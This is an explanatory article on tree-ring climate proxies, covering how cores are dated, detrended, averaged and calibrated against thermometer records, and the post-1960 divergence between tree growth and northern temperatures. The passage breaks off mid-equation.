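# Proxy calibration failure and the tree-ring divergence problem

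## What a climate proxy is and what it assumes

A climate proxy is something measurable in nature that stands in for weather nobody measured at the time. One example is the thickness of a tree ring. Its target, the quantity a researcher wants to estimate, is the temperature of the summer in which the ring grew. Researchers compare ring thickness with temperature over the years that have thermometer readings, fit a relation between them, and use that relation to estimate temperatures in earlier centuries. Proxy calibration failure occurs when the relation stops holding. In the tree-ring divergence problem, which is one case of this failure, measured temperatures in many northern forests rose from about the middle of the twentieth century, but the estimates from tree rings did not rise with them.

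Researchers need proxies because the thermometer record is too short to show whether a warm decade is unusual over a thousand years. Reliable global coverage began only in the 1880s. Verschuren, Matskovsky and colleagues (2026), in *Beech latewood density as a proxy for temperature reconstruction*, worked near a Belgian weather station whose record, one of the longest unbroken ones in Europe, starts in 1833. Records are poorer in the far north. *On the ‘Divergence Problem’ in Northern Forests*, a research review by D'Arrigo, Wilson and colleagues (2007), describes the stations there as sparse and short-lived, often some distance from the trees under study and typically at lower elevations, where the weather can differ.

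Climate proxies include tree rings, ice cores, corals, cave deposits, buried pollen and the yearly layers of mud on lake beds. Tree rings outnumber every other kind in the global databases, according to Björklund, von Arx and colleagues (2019), in *Scientific Merits and Analytical Challenges of Tree‐Ring Densitometry*. Speer (2010), in a textbook on tree-ring science, ranks their dating as the most reliable of any proxy, because researchers match the pattern of wide and narrow rings from tree to tree until every ring has a calendar year. But Speer counts only three tree-ring series in the world that go back 10,000 years or more.

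### Why a tree at the cold edge follows summer warmth

A tree needs warmth, water, light and nutrients, and whichever is in shortest supply, called the limiting factor, controls how much it grows. In southern Arizona the limiting factor is water, so a warmer July doesn't increase tree growth. Speer describes how trees there stop growing in midsummer, when the soil dries out, and start again with the late-summer rains.

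Near the northern or upper limit of a species' range, warmth is usually what limits growth, so trees there form wider rings in warm summers than in cold ones. Fritts and Swetnam (1989) explain in *Dendroecology* that unusual cold reduces growth at the northern or high-altitude limit, while lack of moisture and summer heat reduce it at the southern or low-elevation limit. The same hot summer can therefore produce a wide ring in one place and a narrow ring in another.

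Whether tree rings record temperature therefore depends largely on the site, and researchers looking for a temperature record sample as close to the treeline as they can. *Decadal Variations in Eastern Canada's Taiga Wood Biomass Production*, a study of black spruce in Quebec and Labrador, notes that in earlier research ring widths depended significantly on summer temperature only in the northernmost part of that forest. Across most of the forest, then, the same species is not a useful temperature record, at least by ring width.

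Speer treats the barrel as a first approximation. Several shortages can limit growth at once. Bradley (1999) lists tree age, stored food and soil nutrients among the things that shape a ring, along with sunshine, rain and wind. The most limiting factor can also change during a tree's life.

### What one ring contains

Wood grows from the cambium, a thin layer of dividing cells under the bark. *Biological Basis of Tree-Ring Formation* (Rathgeber, Cuny and Fonti, 2016) describes how a wood cell develops. After a mother cell divides, the new cell swells to 10 to 100 times its original volume, then builds a thick inner wall. Lignin, which stiffens and waterproofs wood, hardens that wall. The cell then dies, leaving an empty tube that carries water. The cambium starts dividing in spring, as days lengthen and temperatures rise, and growth generally peaks around the summer solstice.

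Conifers grow large, thin-walled cells early in the season, which form the earlywood, and smaller, thicker-walled cells later, which form the latewood. The abrupt change from one year's latewood to the next year's earlywood is the ring boundary visible on a stump. Ring width is the distance between consecutive boundaries, and it depends on how many cells the cambium produced and how much they expanded.

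Maximum latewood density is the highest wood density reached in the late-summer part of the ring. Björklund and colleagues explain that solid cell wall weighs about 1.5 grams per cubic centimetre in nearly all tree species, so wood density depends mostly on how much of each cell is wall and how much is hollow. Laboratories usually X-ray a thin strip of wood beside a stepped wedge of known density, convert the brightness of the image into a density profile, and take the peak within each ring. The peak may come from only one or two rows of cells, each about a hundredth of a millimetre across, so an instrument with coarse resolution measures it as too low. Björklund and colleagues compared measurements from 17 laboratories and found systematic differences in density level, which is a good reason to account for them before pooling data.

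The two measures reflect different parts of the summer, because a stem can stop widening well before its density is final. In *Xylogenesis under future climates*, a study of wood formation in a boreal forest, 87% of the balsam firs began enlarging their new cells in June and 72% finished hardening the cell walls in August. *A longer wood growing season does not lead to higher carbon sequestration* reports that the first latewood cells appeared 53 days after the first earlywood cells. Rathgeber and colleagues add that the last cells of the year can need up to two months to complete their walls, because lignin forms slowly and temperature constrains the process.

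In the computer model in *Wood structure explained by complex spatial source-sink interactions*, warmth affects ring width and wood density through different processes. Adding two degrees to every day widened the simulated ring by adding earlywood, and also strongly raised latewood density. Latewood density rose just as much when the extra warmth was applied only to cell-wall thickening, so in the model that effect comes entirely from the walls. Observations of real trees in cold conditions are consistent with this. *Blue rings in trees and shrubs*, a study of cold summers at the northern treeline, cites earlier research linking exceptional cold in the second half of the season to "light rings", whose latewood has very low density.

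Density is usually a better measure of temperature than ring width. According to Björklund and colleagues, it reflects a longer stretch of the warm season and responds to temperature in many places where ring width does not. It also recovers sooner from a bad year, whereas rings may stay narrow after the weather has returned to normal. However, they note that density may track cold extremes more accurately than warm ones, which would make it less reliable for comparisons with recent warming.

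Verschuren and colleagues call the density of conifer latewood the gold standard for year-by-year summer temperatures. They tested a similar measure on a broad-leaved tree, taking cores from 121 beeches in a lowland Belgian forest and measuring the average density of the last fifth of each ring. Between 1833 and 2022, this density correlated with May-to-September temperature at 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match, so temperature accounts for about half of its variation. Ring width in the same trees correlated only weakly with climate. The forest is far from the cold limit of tree growth, so density can evidently follow temperature at sites where width is a poor guide.

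### Calibration and verification

Calibration means fitting the relation between proxy and target over years when both are known. Researchers first remove the part of each tree's growth curve that is due to its age (detrending) and average the rings of many trees into a chronology. They then use regression, which finds a line of best fit, to convert ring values into degrees. To verify the result, they leave some of the thermometer years out of the fit, estimate the temperatures of those years from the rings, and compare the estimates with the thermometer readings.

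The second step is necessary because a good fit is easy to get. Fritts and Swetnam warn that the fitted numbers are specific to the calibration years and may be misleading for other years. Briffa, Schweingruber and colleagues, in *Trees tell of past climates* (1998), add that choosing from many candidate predictors to fit a short temperature record always inflates the match. Their own series from the northern Urals passed the test well, sharing around 70% of its variation with measured summer temperature even in years outside the fit.

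Researchers can follow this procedure without knowing how the proxy works. Fritts and Swetnam describe a 1975 study that calibrated the rings of drought-prone trees in western North America against yearly landings of albacore tuna from 1938 to 1973, then used the rings to estimate landings in earlier years. The link between the trees and the tuna was indirect. The same atmospheric conditions influence tree growth on land and the temperature of the sea surface, and the fish move with the water. The landings were themselves a proxy for the number of fish. The estimates depended on all these relationships staying the same, and a new fishing method could have changed how landings related to fish numbers without any change in the trees or the sea.

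Speer reports that some plant physiologists think nobody should infer environments from tree rings until science can explain each step between photosynthesis and the finished ring. Speer replies that more than a century of research has found consistent, predictable correlations. That is a fair answer for conditions like those of the past century, but the physiologists have a point about other conditions, because understanding the mechanism might show where a correlation will stop holding, which the correlation alone can't do.

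Verification cannot test whether the proxy tracked climate the same way before instrumental records began, because the years researchers hold back come from the same instrumental period as the years they fit. They have no measured temperatures for the summer of 1450, for example, to compare with a reconstruction.

### The uniformity assumption

An estimate for 1450 therefore rests on the uniformity assumption, which is that the relation seen in the calibration years also held outside them. Fritts and Swetnam trace the idea to the geologist James Hutton, who in 1785 proposed a uniform order of nature, now usually summed up as "the present is the key to the past". They note that the assumption requires only that the relationships governing climate and growth were the same, so past climates and past growth may have been quite different from today's.

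The meaning of the principle is disputed. *Reconciling the community with a concept* (2017) argues that it concerns the laws of nature and does not imply a stable link between climate and tree growth. On this view, a shift in the link reflects researchers' incomplete understanding of how trees grow rather than a failure of the principle. This seems right as a matter of definition, but temperature reconstructions still depend on a stable link, and researchers can no longer cite a law of nature to justify assuming one. They need evidence for the link at each site.

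Two things must be true for it to hold. The same factor must stay limiting, and nothing new may begin to affect the proxy.

Warming itself can violate the requirement that the same factor keep limiting growth. If summers at the treeline warm until the trees have all the warmth they can use, another factor becomes limiting. If that factor is water, the rings follow rainfall from then on. Speer states the general rule that once a scarce factor becomes abundant, another is likely to become limiting. Here the proxy fails without any outside influence on the forest, because temperature has moved out of the range in which the rings follow it. A calibration on cooler years would not reveal this limit.

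Estimates can also go wrong when something new starts to affect tree growth. Fritts and Swetnam give the example of pollution, which they call a "no analog" condition because it has no counterpart in earlier records. Speer points to carbon dioxide, which rose from 280 parts per million before the industrial revolution to close to 380 when the textbook appeared. Most of the weather data that researchers use for calibration were recorded after this rise began. Buentgen (2021) adds "Arctic dimming", a reduction in the sunlight reaching the ground in the second half of the twentieth century. Such an influence can distort the estimates without becoming the limiting factor. If it steadily raises or lowers growth, it shifts every estimate, even though the rings still reflect good and bad summers much as before.

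The two dangers can occur together. Fritts and Swetnam cite a study of trees downwind of a single pollution source. After emission controls were installed, the rings became wider on average and varied more from year to year, probably because pollution had been limiting growth and climate became the limiting factor again once the air cleared. Anyone who had calibrated those trees during the polluted years would have found only a weak relation between ring width and temperature, and would then have wrongly applied it to the earlier centuries of clean air.

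### The divergence problem

D'Arrigo and colleagues define the divergence problem as a weakening, in recent decades, of the response to mean temperature among trees at some northern sites where temperature used to limit growth. The first report, in 1995, concerned white spruce in Alaska. Three years later Briffa and colleagues, averaging more than 300 sites around the Northern Hemisphere, showed that both ring width and latewood density diverged from measured temperatures after about 1950 or 1960. The proxy and temperature can drift apart over decades (trend divergence), stop rising and falling together from year to year, or both. Not all trees show the problem. The wood density of Engelmann spruce in one Colorado forest kept a stable relation with August temperatures through 127 years of measurements and captured the recent warming, according to *Lack of cold temperatures is driving recent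 high-summer warming in the southern Rocky Mountains*. The causes of divergence are hard to separate because many of the candidates changed together over the twentieth century. Divergence also casts doubt on reconstructions of earlier centuries, because the relation could have failed then too, with no thermometer records to reveal it.

Counts of staff, signatures and approvals are also proxies. They stand in for human influence, meaning how different an outcome would have been if the people involved had judged differently. Here too, the question is whether the counts still track that influence once AI does the work.

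## How tree cores become temperature estimates

Researchers turn wood into temperatures in a series of steps, and a choice at an early step can limit what the later ones are able to recover. *A Model-Based Approach to Climate Reconstruction Using Tree-Ring Data* (Schofield, Barker and colleagues, 2015) applies the procedure in several ways to Scots pines from around Lake Torneträsk in northern Sweden. The full collection holds ring widths from 587 living and long-dead trees near the northern treeline, and the study used 247 of them. A weather station at nearby Abisko supplied June-to-August temperatures for 1913 to 1995. The aim was to estimate June-to-August temperatures for every year from 1496 to 1912.

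### From the forest to a dated ring

Researchers first choose a site, because the factor that most limits tree growth there determines which kind of weather the rings can record. According to Sheppard (2010) in *Dendroclimatology*, a review of the field, they then pick trees that look old and show no sign of disturbance by fire, wind, animals, earthquakes, eruptions or people. They drill into the trunk with a hollow borer, usually at about chest height, and draw out a thin core that runs from the bark towards the centre. Well-preserved dead trunks extend the record to years before any living tree had sprouted.

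Researchers can date a tree's rings by counting inwards from the bark, one ring per year, but in a very bad year a tree may form no ring at the height of the core. The count is then wrong for every ring further in. Researchers catch such errors by matching ring patterns between trees (crossdating). If one core matches its neighbours back to 1816 but is offset by a year before that, it is probably missing a ring. Researchers also use crossdating to date dead wood, because the outer rings of a dead trunk overlap in time with the inner rings of older living trees. Sheppard notes that some collections never match well enough to date. When a collection does, researchers check the dates by correlating each tree with a master series built from all the trees at the site.

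Crossdating needs only the quick changes from one year to the next. Cook, Briffa and colleagues (1995), in *The 'segment length curse' in long tree-ring chronology development for palaeoclimatic studies*, recall that C. W. Ferguson published a 7,104-year chronology of bristlecone pine in 1969 after filtering out its slow variation. Ferguson knew that this removed slow changes due to climate, but the loss did no harm because the chronology was meant for dating. Comparing the climate of the twentieth century with that of the eleventh requires these slow changes, and preserving them has proved much harder than dating the rings.

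### Removing the effect of age

A pine's rings usually get narrower as it ages, even in a steady climate, because the tree spreads a similar amount of new wood around an ever larger trunk. If many trees at a site were young in 1700, a plain average of their ring widths would show a burst of growth around then that was unrelated to the weather.

Detrending is meant to remove the effect of a tree's age on ring width. Researchers estimate how wide each ring should have been given the tree's age when it formed, then divide the measured width by the expected width. In the resulting index, 1.0 means the ring was as wide as expected, and 1.2 means it was 20% wider.

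The traditional method fits a separate curve of expected growth to each tree. The commonest choice is the modified negative exponential:

G(t) = a·e^(−bt) + k

Here G(t) is the expected ring width in year t of the tree's life, and k is the width at which the rings of old trees level off. The first rings are wider than k by the amount a, and b sets how quickly they narrow. Many trees grow faster for some years before the decline begins, which this formula can't represent. The Hugershoff curve can:

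G(t) = a·t^b·e^(−gt) + d

The term t^b makes growth rise in the early years, the exponential term makes it fall later, and d is the final level. Fang, Gou and colleagues (2010), in *Removing Biological Trends from Tree-Ring Series*, describe a drawback of this extra flexibility, an "end-fitting problem" in which unusual growth during one part of a tree's life biases the Hugershoff curve in other parts.

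Often neither formula fits, and the software then uses something simpler. *Detrend a Ring-Width Series*, a manual page for the tree-ring software package dplR, explains that if the fitted exponential doesn't decline, or falls to zero or below, the program tries a straight line. If that line slopes upwards, the default setting replaces it with a horizontal line at the tree's mean ring width. Andy Bunn, who wrote the program, calls detrending "a dark art" and warns users against automating it without looking at each tree.

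The fallback rules also bias chronologies against downward trends. Melvin and Briffa (2008), in *A "signal-free" approach to dendroclimatic standardisation*, point out that the rules fit a falling curve to a tree whose rings narrowed during its life, which removes the trend, but fit a horizontal line to a tree whose rings widened, which preserves it. Chronologies made this way can slope upwards or stay level, but never slope downwards. A long cooling would disappear from such a record, while part of a long warming could survive.

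### Why slow climate change disappears

A curve fitted to a single tree follows any slow change in ring width, whatever the cause. If summers cooled steadily during a pine's 200-year life, its rings would narrow from both age and cold. The fitted curve would include both effects, so dividing the ring widths by it would remove the effect of the cooling along with that of age.

Differences between trees that lived at different times disappear too. If one pine lived through two cold centuries and formed rings averaging 0.8 millimetres, and another lived through two warm centuries and averaged 1.0, dividing each tree's ring widths by its own curve gives both an average index of 1.0. A chronology that joins them then shows no difference between the cold and warm centuries.

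Cook and colleagues named this problem the segment length curse, a segment being the run of rings from one tree. Adding more trees does not solve it. An 8,000-year chronology built from 500-year segments cannot show changes that take longer than about 500 years. That limit is theoretical, and they suggest that the realistic one is closer to a third of the segment length. The Torneträsk pines have an average segment of 179 years, so by this rule separate curves would reliably preserve only changes that take about 60 years or less.

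They tested the idea on one Californian bristlecone pine with 2,757 rings. Treating its growth as if it were the true climate signal, they cut the series at random into overlapping pieces of equal length, detrended each piece separately and averaged the pieces back together. They then compared swings longer than 200 years in the rebuilt series with those in the original. The table gives the correlations for three detrending methods.

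| Length of each piece | Horizontal line at the mean | Straight line, falling or level only | Straight line of any slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 500 years | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| 200 years | 0.24 | 0.03 | −0.37 |

The figure of 0.69 leaves out the first 250 years, which the detrending had badly distorted. With 200-year pieces and lines of any slope, the correlation turned negative, so the rebuilt record tended to show slow rises where the tree had slow declines. Some of this pine's growth may have had causes other than climate, but that hardly weakens the experiment, because the arithmetic would reduce any slow signal, whatever its cause. The 200-year case is also realistic, since Cook and colleagues describe segments of that length as typical of the long European oak chronology.

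### One growth curve for a whole region

Regional curve standardization tries to avoid the segment length curse by using the same growth curve for every tree. Researchers line up the ring series by tree age instead of calendar year, so the tenth ring of a pine that sprouted in 1500 is next to the tenth ring of one that sprouted in 1800. They then average the rings at each age. Because each average includes rings from good and bad summers, the effects of climate largely cancel, leaving mostly the effect of age. Researchers smooth these averages into a curve, divide each tree's ring measurements by it, and return the resulting indices to their calendar years.

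With a shared curve, a tree's index can stay below 1.0 for its whole life. If the expected width in the example above averages 0.9 millimetres, the pine from the cold centuries has an average index of 0.89 and the pine from the warm ones 1.11, so the indices preserve the difference between the two periods.

Simulations support the regional curve method for recovering slow change. In *Using a Simulation Model to Compare Methods of Tree-Ring Detrending*, Bunn, Sharac and Graumlich (2004) generated artificial ring series with known influences on growth, then detrended them with a regional curve and with separate negative exponential curves. The regional curve better recovered influences lasting hundreds of years, but the two methods performed alike over years and decades. The Torneträsk pines show the same contrast. Schofield and colleagues obtained a pronounced cold period from 1600 to about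 1750 when they used a regional curve. When they fitted a separate curve to each tree, the estimates stayed centred on the modern average and the long cold period largely disappeared.

The method depends on the strong assumption that all trees of the same age would grow alike in the same climate. When Schofield and colleagues let each Torneträsk pine have its own growth rate, they found clear differences between trees, so the assumption looks doubtful even at a site well suited to the method. If the surviving wood from some century comes mostly from vigorous trees, that century will look warm in the chronology. Cook and colleagues add that a growth curve estimated from one period may not suit another. They also warn that the method needs many trees, which are hard to find for early centuries. It fails where the trees are all about the same age, because they were all young in the same years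 and nobody can separate the effect of youth from that of the weather.

Briffa and colleagues processed the same wood-density data from the northern Urals with separate curves and with a regional curve. The regional curve preserved much more variation from century to century, but they had no temperature record long enough to verify that variation. A regional curve may restore some of the slow change that separate curves certainly lose, but it risks adding slow change that never happened.

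### Signal-free detrending

Separate curves also cause errors over decades, particularly near the ends of a series. Melvin and Briffa simulated a 200-year tree whose rings narrowed steadily, then increased its growth by 20% for two decades near the end. The increase tilted the fitted line upwards at that end, so the indices for the tree's last years came out below 1.0, although nothing had slowed its growth.

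Such distortions mostly average out in the middle of a long chronology, because any given year falls early in the life of some trees and late in the life of others. They do not average out at the modern end, because most of the series end within a few years of each other, when the trees were cored. Researchers compare these same years with thermometer records, and Esper (2009) argues that detrending can itself produce some divergence.

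Melvin and Briffa's remedy is to take the shared climate signal out of the measurements before fitting the growth curves:

1. Build a first chronology in the ordinary way, with a separate curve for each tree.
2. Divide every ring width by the chronology's value for that year. If the chronology stands at 1.2, a ring of 1.2 millimetres becomes 1.0, an estimate of how much the tree would have grown in an average year.
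3. Fit new growth curves to these adjusted widths.
4. Divide the original widths by the new curves and average the results into a new chronology.
5. Repeat from the second step until the chronology stops changing.

This reduces the distortion at the ends, but it can't restore the slow change that separate curves remove. Melvin and Briffa acknowledge that the overall slope of the finished chronology remains arbitrary, so researchers need other evidence to set it.

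### Averaging the trees

Researchers next average the indices of all the trees for each year to produce the chronology. Shade, injury and soil affect each tree differently, so their effects tend to cancel in the average, while the effect of the weather, which all the trees share, remains. If the differences are independent from tree to tree, the noise they add shrinks with the square root of the number of trees, so an average of four trees has half the noise of a single tree, and an average of 25 has one-fifth. According to Sheppard, researchers usually use 20 or more trees per site.

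Old wood is scarce, so the early centuries of most chronologies depend on few trees, and the small sample alone makes them more variable. In *Adjustment for proxy number and coherence in a large-scale temperature reconstruction*, Frank, Esper and Cook (2007) examined a well-known reconstruction from 2002 whose variability increased back in time. Correcting for the changing number of samples lowered its peak medieval warmth by about 0.4 °C in single years and 0.2 °C in 40-year averages. These are large corrections for a record used mainly to compare medieval with modern warmth.

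Most researchers treat the finished chronology as data. Schofield and colleagues object that this leaves the uncertainty from detrending and averaging out of the calculation and makes the error margins on the final temperatures too narrow. They prefer to fit age, climate and temperature in one statistical model.

### Three ways of fitting rings to thermometers

The chronology has no units, so calibration has to convert it to degrees. Let P be the number of standard deviations by which the chronology's value in a given year is above or below its average in the calibration years. Let s be the standard deviation of the measured temperatures in those years, and r the correlation between the chronology and those temperatures. Each of the three usual methods estimates the temperature anomaly (the departure from the calibration average) by multiplying P by a constant.

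Inverse regression finds the straight line that best predicts temperature from rings. It is called inverse because it predicts a cause, temperature, from its effect, ring growth. Classical calibration fits the line that best predicts rings from temperature, then solves the equation for temperature. Variance matching, also called scaling, adjusts the chronology so that its mean and standard deviation equal those of the thermometer record, without fitting a line. *Reconstructing past temperatures from natural proxies and estimated climate forcings* (2014) describes a common version for large regions, in which researchers take a weighted average of many proxies and then scale that average.

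If a chronology correlates with temperature at 0.7 and s is 1 °C, a summer that was truly 1.0 °C warmer than average raises P by 0.7 on average. The rest of the variation in P is unrelated to temperature and has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.7²), or about 0.71. Each method multiplies the temperature signal and this noise by the same constant.

| Method | Estimated anomaly | Average estimate for a true 1.0 °C | Noise in a single year |
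|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse regression | r·s·P | 0.49 °C | 0.50 °C |
| Variance matching | s·P | 0.70 °C | 0.71 °C |
| Classical calibration | (s/r)·P | 1.0 °C | 1.02 °C |

Inverse regression thus loses about half of the anomaly, while classical calibration recovers all of it but with twice the noise. Inverse regression loses this much because ring widths are noisy. A wide ring may reflect a warm summer or chance, so the best single estimate of the temperature is closer to the average than the ring alone would suggest.

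The better calibration method depends on whether the estimate is for a single summer or a long-term average. For one summer in this example, inverse regression has the smaller typical error unless the true anomaly exceeds about 1.7 °C. Averaging thirty summers cuts the noise by a factor of more than five, if the noise is independent from year to year, but does not reduce inverse regression's loss of amplitude. Classical calibration then has the smaller error for any anomaly beyond about 0.3 °C. Most users of these records care about long periods that differ from the present, and for them the loss of amplitude matters more than the noise.

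Esper, Frank and colleagues (2005), in *Effect of scaling and regression on reconstructed temperature amplitude*, measured how the choice of calibration method changed the temperature range of four published reconstructions of the past millennium. In one of them, the difference between the coldest decade, the 1690s, and the warmest, the 1930s, was 0.62 °C after variance matching. The correlation with measured temperature was 0.55, so inverse regression reduced the difference to 0.34 °C. They also warn that a graph joining a regressed reconstruction to the thermometer record makes recent changes look larger than earlier ones, because regression has shrunk the changes in the reconstruction but not those in the thermometer readings.

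The National Research Council's *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (2006), a review for the US government's science advisers, describes a test of this effect with known temperatures. Zorita and von Storch took temperatures from a climate model, added random noise to create artificial proxies, and reconstructed the model's temperatures by regression. The reconstructions varied less than the true temperatures, and the more noise they added, the greater the loss. The Council nevertheless defends regression as the most precise method in terms of squared error, and argues that inflating the estimates to restore their variability makes them less accurate. (Confusingly, it uses "inverse regression" as a name for classical calibration.)

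That defence holds for past years that resemble the calibration years. Schofield and colleagues note that classical calibration does better when the true temperature was far from the modern average, a situation many reconstructions set out to investigate. Yet almost all reconstructions use inverse regression or something close to it, partly because classical calibration can give absurd results. At Torneträsk, it gave some past summers an average temperature below 0 °C, although pines need growing-season temperatures of at least 4 or 5 °C to survive. Schofield and colleagues take this as a sign that the assumed relation between rings and temperature is wrong somewhere. Inverse regression would hide the same error because it pulls every estimate towards the modern average whether or not the relation is right, so plausible temperatures from it are weak evidence that the calibration is sound.

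Other decisions also affect the reconstructed temperatures. Esper and colleagues found that calibrating one reconstruction on 1900 to 1977 instead of 1856 to 1980 increased its range by 49%, or 0.35 °C. Choices of season, region, period and fitting method could together change the range by about 0.5 °C, as much as the entire change in the hemisphere's temperature that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had reported for 1000 to 1998. *The influence of decision-making in tree ring-based climate reconstructions* reports a double-blind experiment that produced 15 different reconstructions of northern summer temperature from a single network of ring-width data.

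### Testing on withheld years

To verify a reconstruction, researchers usually split the thermometer years in two, fit the model to one part, and test it on the other. They often swap the parts and repeat the test, and they commonly use three scores to judge the results.

Correlation measures how closely the estimates and observations rise and fall together. It ignores any constant difference between them and any difference in scale.

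The reduction of error, or RE, compares the estimates with a very simple forecast, which is to guess the average temperature of the calibration years every time:

RE = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the estimates) / (sum of squared errors of guessing the calibration mean)

The coefficient of efficiency, or CE, has the same form but a harder comparison. The constant guess is now the average of the withheld years themselves, which a real forecaster could not have known:

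CE = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the estimates) / (sum of squared errors of guessing the mean of the withheld years)

Perfect estimates score 1 on both RE and CE. A score of zero means the estimates do no better than the constant guess, and negative scores have no lower limit. CE can never be higher than RE, and the gap between them grows as the two periods differ more in average temperature.

Suppose the average anomaly in the calibration years was zero, the withheld years were warm, and every estimate was 1.2 °C too low.

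| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed anomaly (°C) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Estimated anomaly (°C) | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The estimates follow every rise and fall exactly, so the correlation is 1. Their squared errors add up to 5 × 1.2², or 7.2. Guessing the calibration mean of zero each year gives squared errors that total 7.6, so RE is 1 − 7.2/7.6, or about 0.05. Guessing 1.2, the mean of the withheld years, gives a total of 0.40, so CE is 1 − 7.2/0.40, or −17.

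These estimates show none of the warming. Their average is zero, as if the climate had never changed. Yet the correlation is perfect, and RE is slightly positive, which researchers ordinarily take as a sign of some skill. Year-to-year agreement is therefore very weak evidence that a proxy follows a trend.

Only CE, of the three scores, reveals the fault, and only because the withheld years were warmer than the calibration years. If the withheld years had also averaged zero, a proxy that followed the yearly ups and downs but missed every lasting change would have passed all three tests. The opposite failure is also possible. The National Research Council explains that a high RE with a low CE can mean that a reconstruction captured the change in average temperature between the two periods but not the variation within the withheld period. The estimates themselves are therefore worth examining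 along with the scores.

### Why a century of readings gives few tests of slow change

A hundred years of overlap between tree rings and thermometer records is enough to test whether the rings track temperature changes from one year to the next. It provides far fewer tests of whether they track warmings that last fifty years, because the fifty annual readings taken during such a warming all belong to a single event.

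By the National Research Council's rough rule, the number of independent pieces of information a record contains about changes that take a decade or longer is about twice its length in years divided by ten. One influential reconstruction had 45 withheld years, which gives nine pieces, too few in the Council's view to measure skill properly. By the same rule, withholding half of a century-long record provides about ten pieces of information on changes of a decade or longer, and only two on changes of fifty years or longer.

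A shared trend can easily produce a good score in these conditions. Any two things that both rose during the twentieth century will correlate, whether or not one affects the other, and the Council warns that the correlation may be weak once the trend is removed from both. Persistent errors add to this problem. Janson and Rajaratnam (2013) note in *A Methodology for Robust Multiproxy Paleoclimate Reconstructions* that errors in fitted proxies tend to carry over from one year to the next, so neighbouring years partly repeat the same information.

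Smoothing the data doesn't help, even though it often improves the apparent fit. In three of the four reconstructions that Esper and colleagues examined, the correlation with temperature was below 0.3 for variation on timescales shorter than 20 years and above 0.8 for slower variation, so regression on smoothed data would lose much less amplitude. But the higher correlation comes from the years 1856 to 1980, which by the Council's rule contain only about a dozen independent pieces of information at this scale. Briffa and colleagues point out that leaving out recent decades because of divergence reduces the number further.

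Simulated forests allow reconstructions to be tested against known temperatures from centuries before thermometer records, which real forests don't. In *Ambiguity of large scale temperature reconstructions from artificial tree growth*, Bothe and Zanchettin (2012) calculated how trees would have grown in two climate-model runs covering the past millennium, with temperature or moisture limiting growth each month. They calibrated reconstructions on the model years 1850 to 2000 and checked them against the model's temperatures back to 801. Even where the fit explained as much as 60% of the temperature variation in the calibration years, CE for the earlier years was commonly negative. Virtual trees are simpler than real ones, so the exact figures may not carry over to real forests, but the experiment shows that a reconstruction can fit 150 years well and still be poor for the thousand years before.

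Schofield and colleagues had the same difficulty with their real pines. One of their models assumed that summer temperature had varied around a constant average since 1496, and another allowed the average to change smoothly over time. The models largely agreed on which periods had been relatively warm or cold, but their most extreme estimates for the coldest part of the seventeenth century differed by more than 4 °C. When the researchers withheld each half of the Abisko temperatures in turn, the two models predicted the missing summers about equally well, so the thermometer record was almost no help in deciding how cold the coldest periods had been.

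## What happened after about 1960

*Tree ring width and density evidence of climatic and potential forest change* (Jacoby and D'Arrigo, 1995) reported that ring width and wood density gave different temperature histories in Alaskan white spruce, where the divergence was first noticed. Ring widths indicated that annual temperatures had risen over the past century, peaked in the 1940s and since remained near their highest level in three centuries. Densities indicated that recent summers were warm, but no warmer than some before 1900.

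Jacoby and D'Arrigo suggested that warmer and drier years might be changing how the trees responded to climate. D'Arrigo and colleagues report that the temperature signal in both ring width and density had weakened in recent decades, while the trees' correlation with local rain and snowfall had increased. In a statistical model that allowed the correlation with rain and snowfall to change over time, it first became significant after the 1960s.

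### A network of more than 300 sites

Alaska might have been a special case. Briffa and colleagues could check this with their hemisphere-wide network of conifers, which grew at generally cool, moist sites in the far northern forests or high in mountains further south. By 2000 the network had grown to 387 density chronologies. *Large-scale temperature information in tree-ring density data* (Briffa, Osborn and colleagues, 2000) divided them into nine regions: two in Europe, two in Siberia, three in North America, one in Central Asia and one on the Tibetan Plateau.

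The target was the average temperature from April to September. *Annually resolved patterns of summer temperature over the Northern Hemisphere* (Osborn, Briffa and colleagues, 2012) calls this the best single season for the network as a whole, although some trees in eastern Siberia respond to a shorter one. Almost half of the 387 chronologies correlated with local temperature at 0.5 or higher. Osborn and colleagues discarded 46 whose correlations were too weak to rule out chance. Because averaging reduces noise, the 1998 network's average density had a stronger correlation with average summer temperature, 0.70 between 1881 and 1975, than most of its individual chronologies had with local temperature.

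Briffa and colleagues then removed all variation slower than about ten years from both series. The remaining year-to-year changes correlated at about 0.7 over 1881–1981. When they instead smoothed both series to keep only changes over a decade or more, the correlation was 0.89 for 1881–1960, but extending the comparison to 1981 lowered it to 0.64. The shared variance fell from 79% to 41%.

The first eighty years are the same in both calculations, so the 21 extra years caused the whole drop. During those 21 years, measured temperatures rose while average wood density fell. Ring width also diverged from temperature.

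By the National Research Council's rough rule, twenty-one years of data contain only about four independent pieces of information about slow change, so one such mismatch could be an accident. Chance is a less convincing explanation here because Briffa and colleagues found the same mismatch when they averaged the trees over several parts of continents. Their companion paper, *Reduced sensitivity of recent tree growth to temperature at high northern latitudes* (1998), describes a progressive fall in density through the second half of the century.

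The year-to-year figure of 0.7 covers the whole century, so it could mask some weakening after 1960. Other evidence suggests that any weakening was small. The network's average density dropped in 1992, the year after Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines and some three decades after the slow trends had separated. Osborn and colleagues also report that the decline had virtually no effect on year-to-year relationships when they calibrated the data on 1911–1990.

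### Two kinds of divergence

In Alaska, the year-to-year agreement between ring width and temperature weakened. D'Arrigo and colleagues combined ring-width series from five parts of the state and compared them with June–July temperatures. In 31-year windows, the correlation was between 0.5 and 0.6 early in the twentieth century and near zero by the end. To test whether a difference in trend was the only reason, they converted both series into year-to-year changes, and the correlation still halved.

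| Tree-ring data | Timescale | Earlier comparison | Later or longer comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density across the northern network | Decades | 0.89 (1881–1960) | 0.64 (1881–1981) |
| Density across the northern network | Year to year | – | about 0.7 (1881–1981) |
| Ring width in Alaska | Year to year | 0.62 (1910–1969) | 0.31 (1970–2002) |

A simple model shows how the two results differ. Suppose the tree-ring value P in year t is

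P(t) = b·T(t) + D(t) + e(t)

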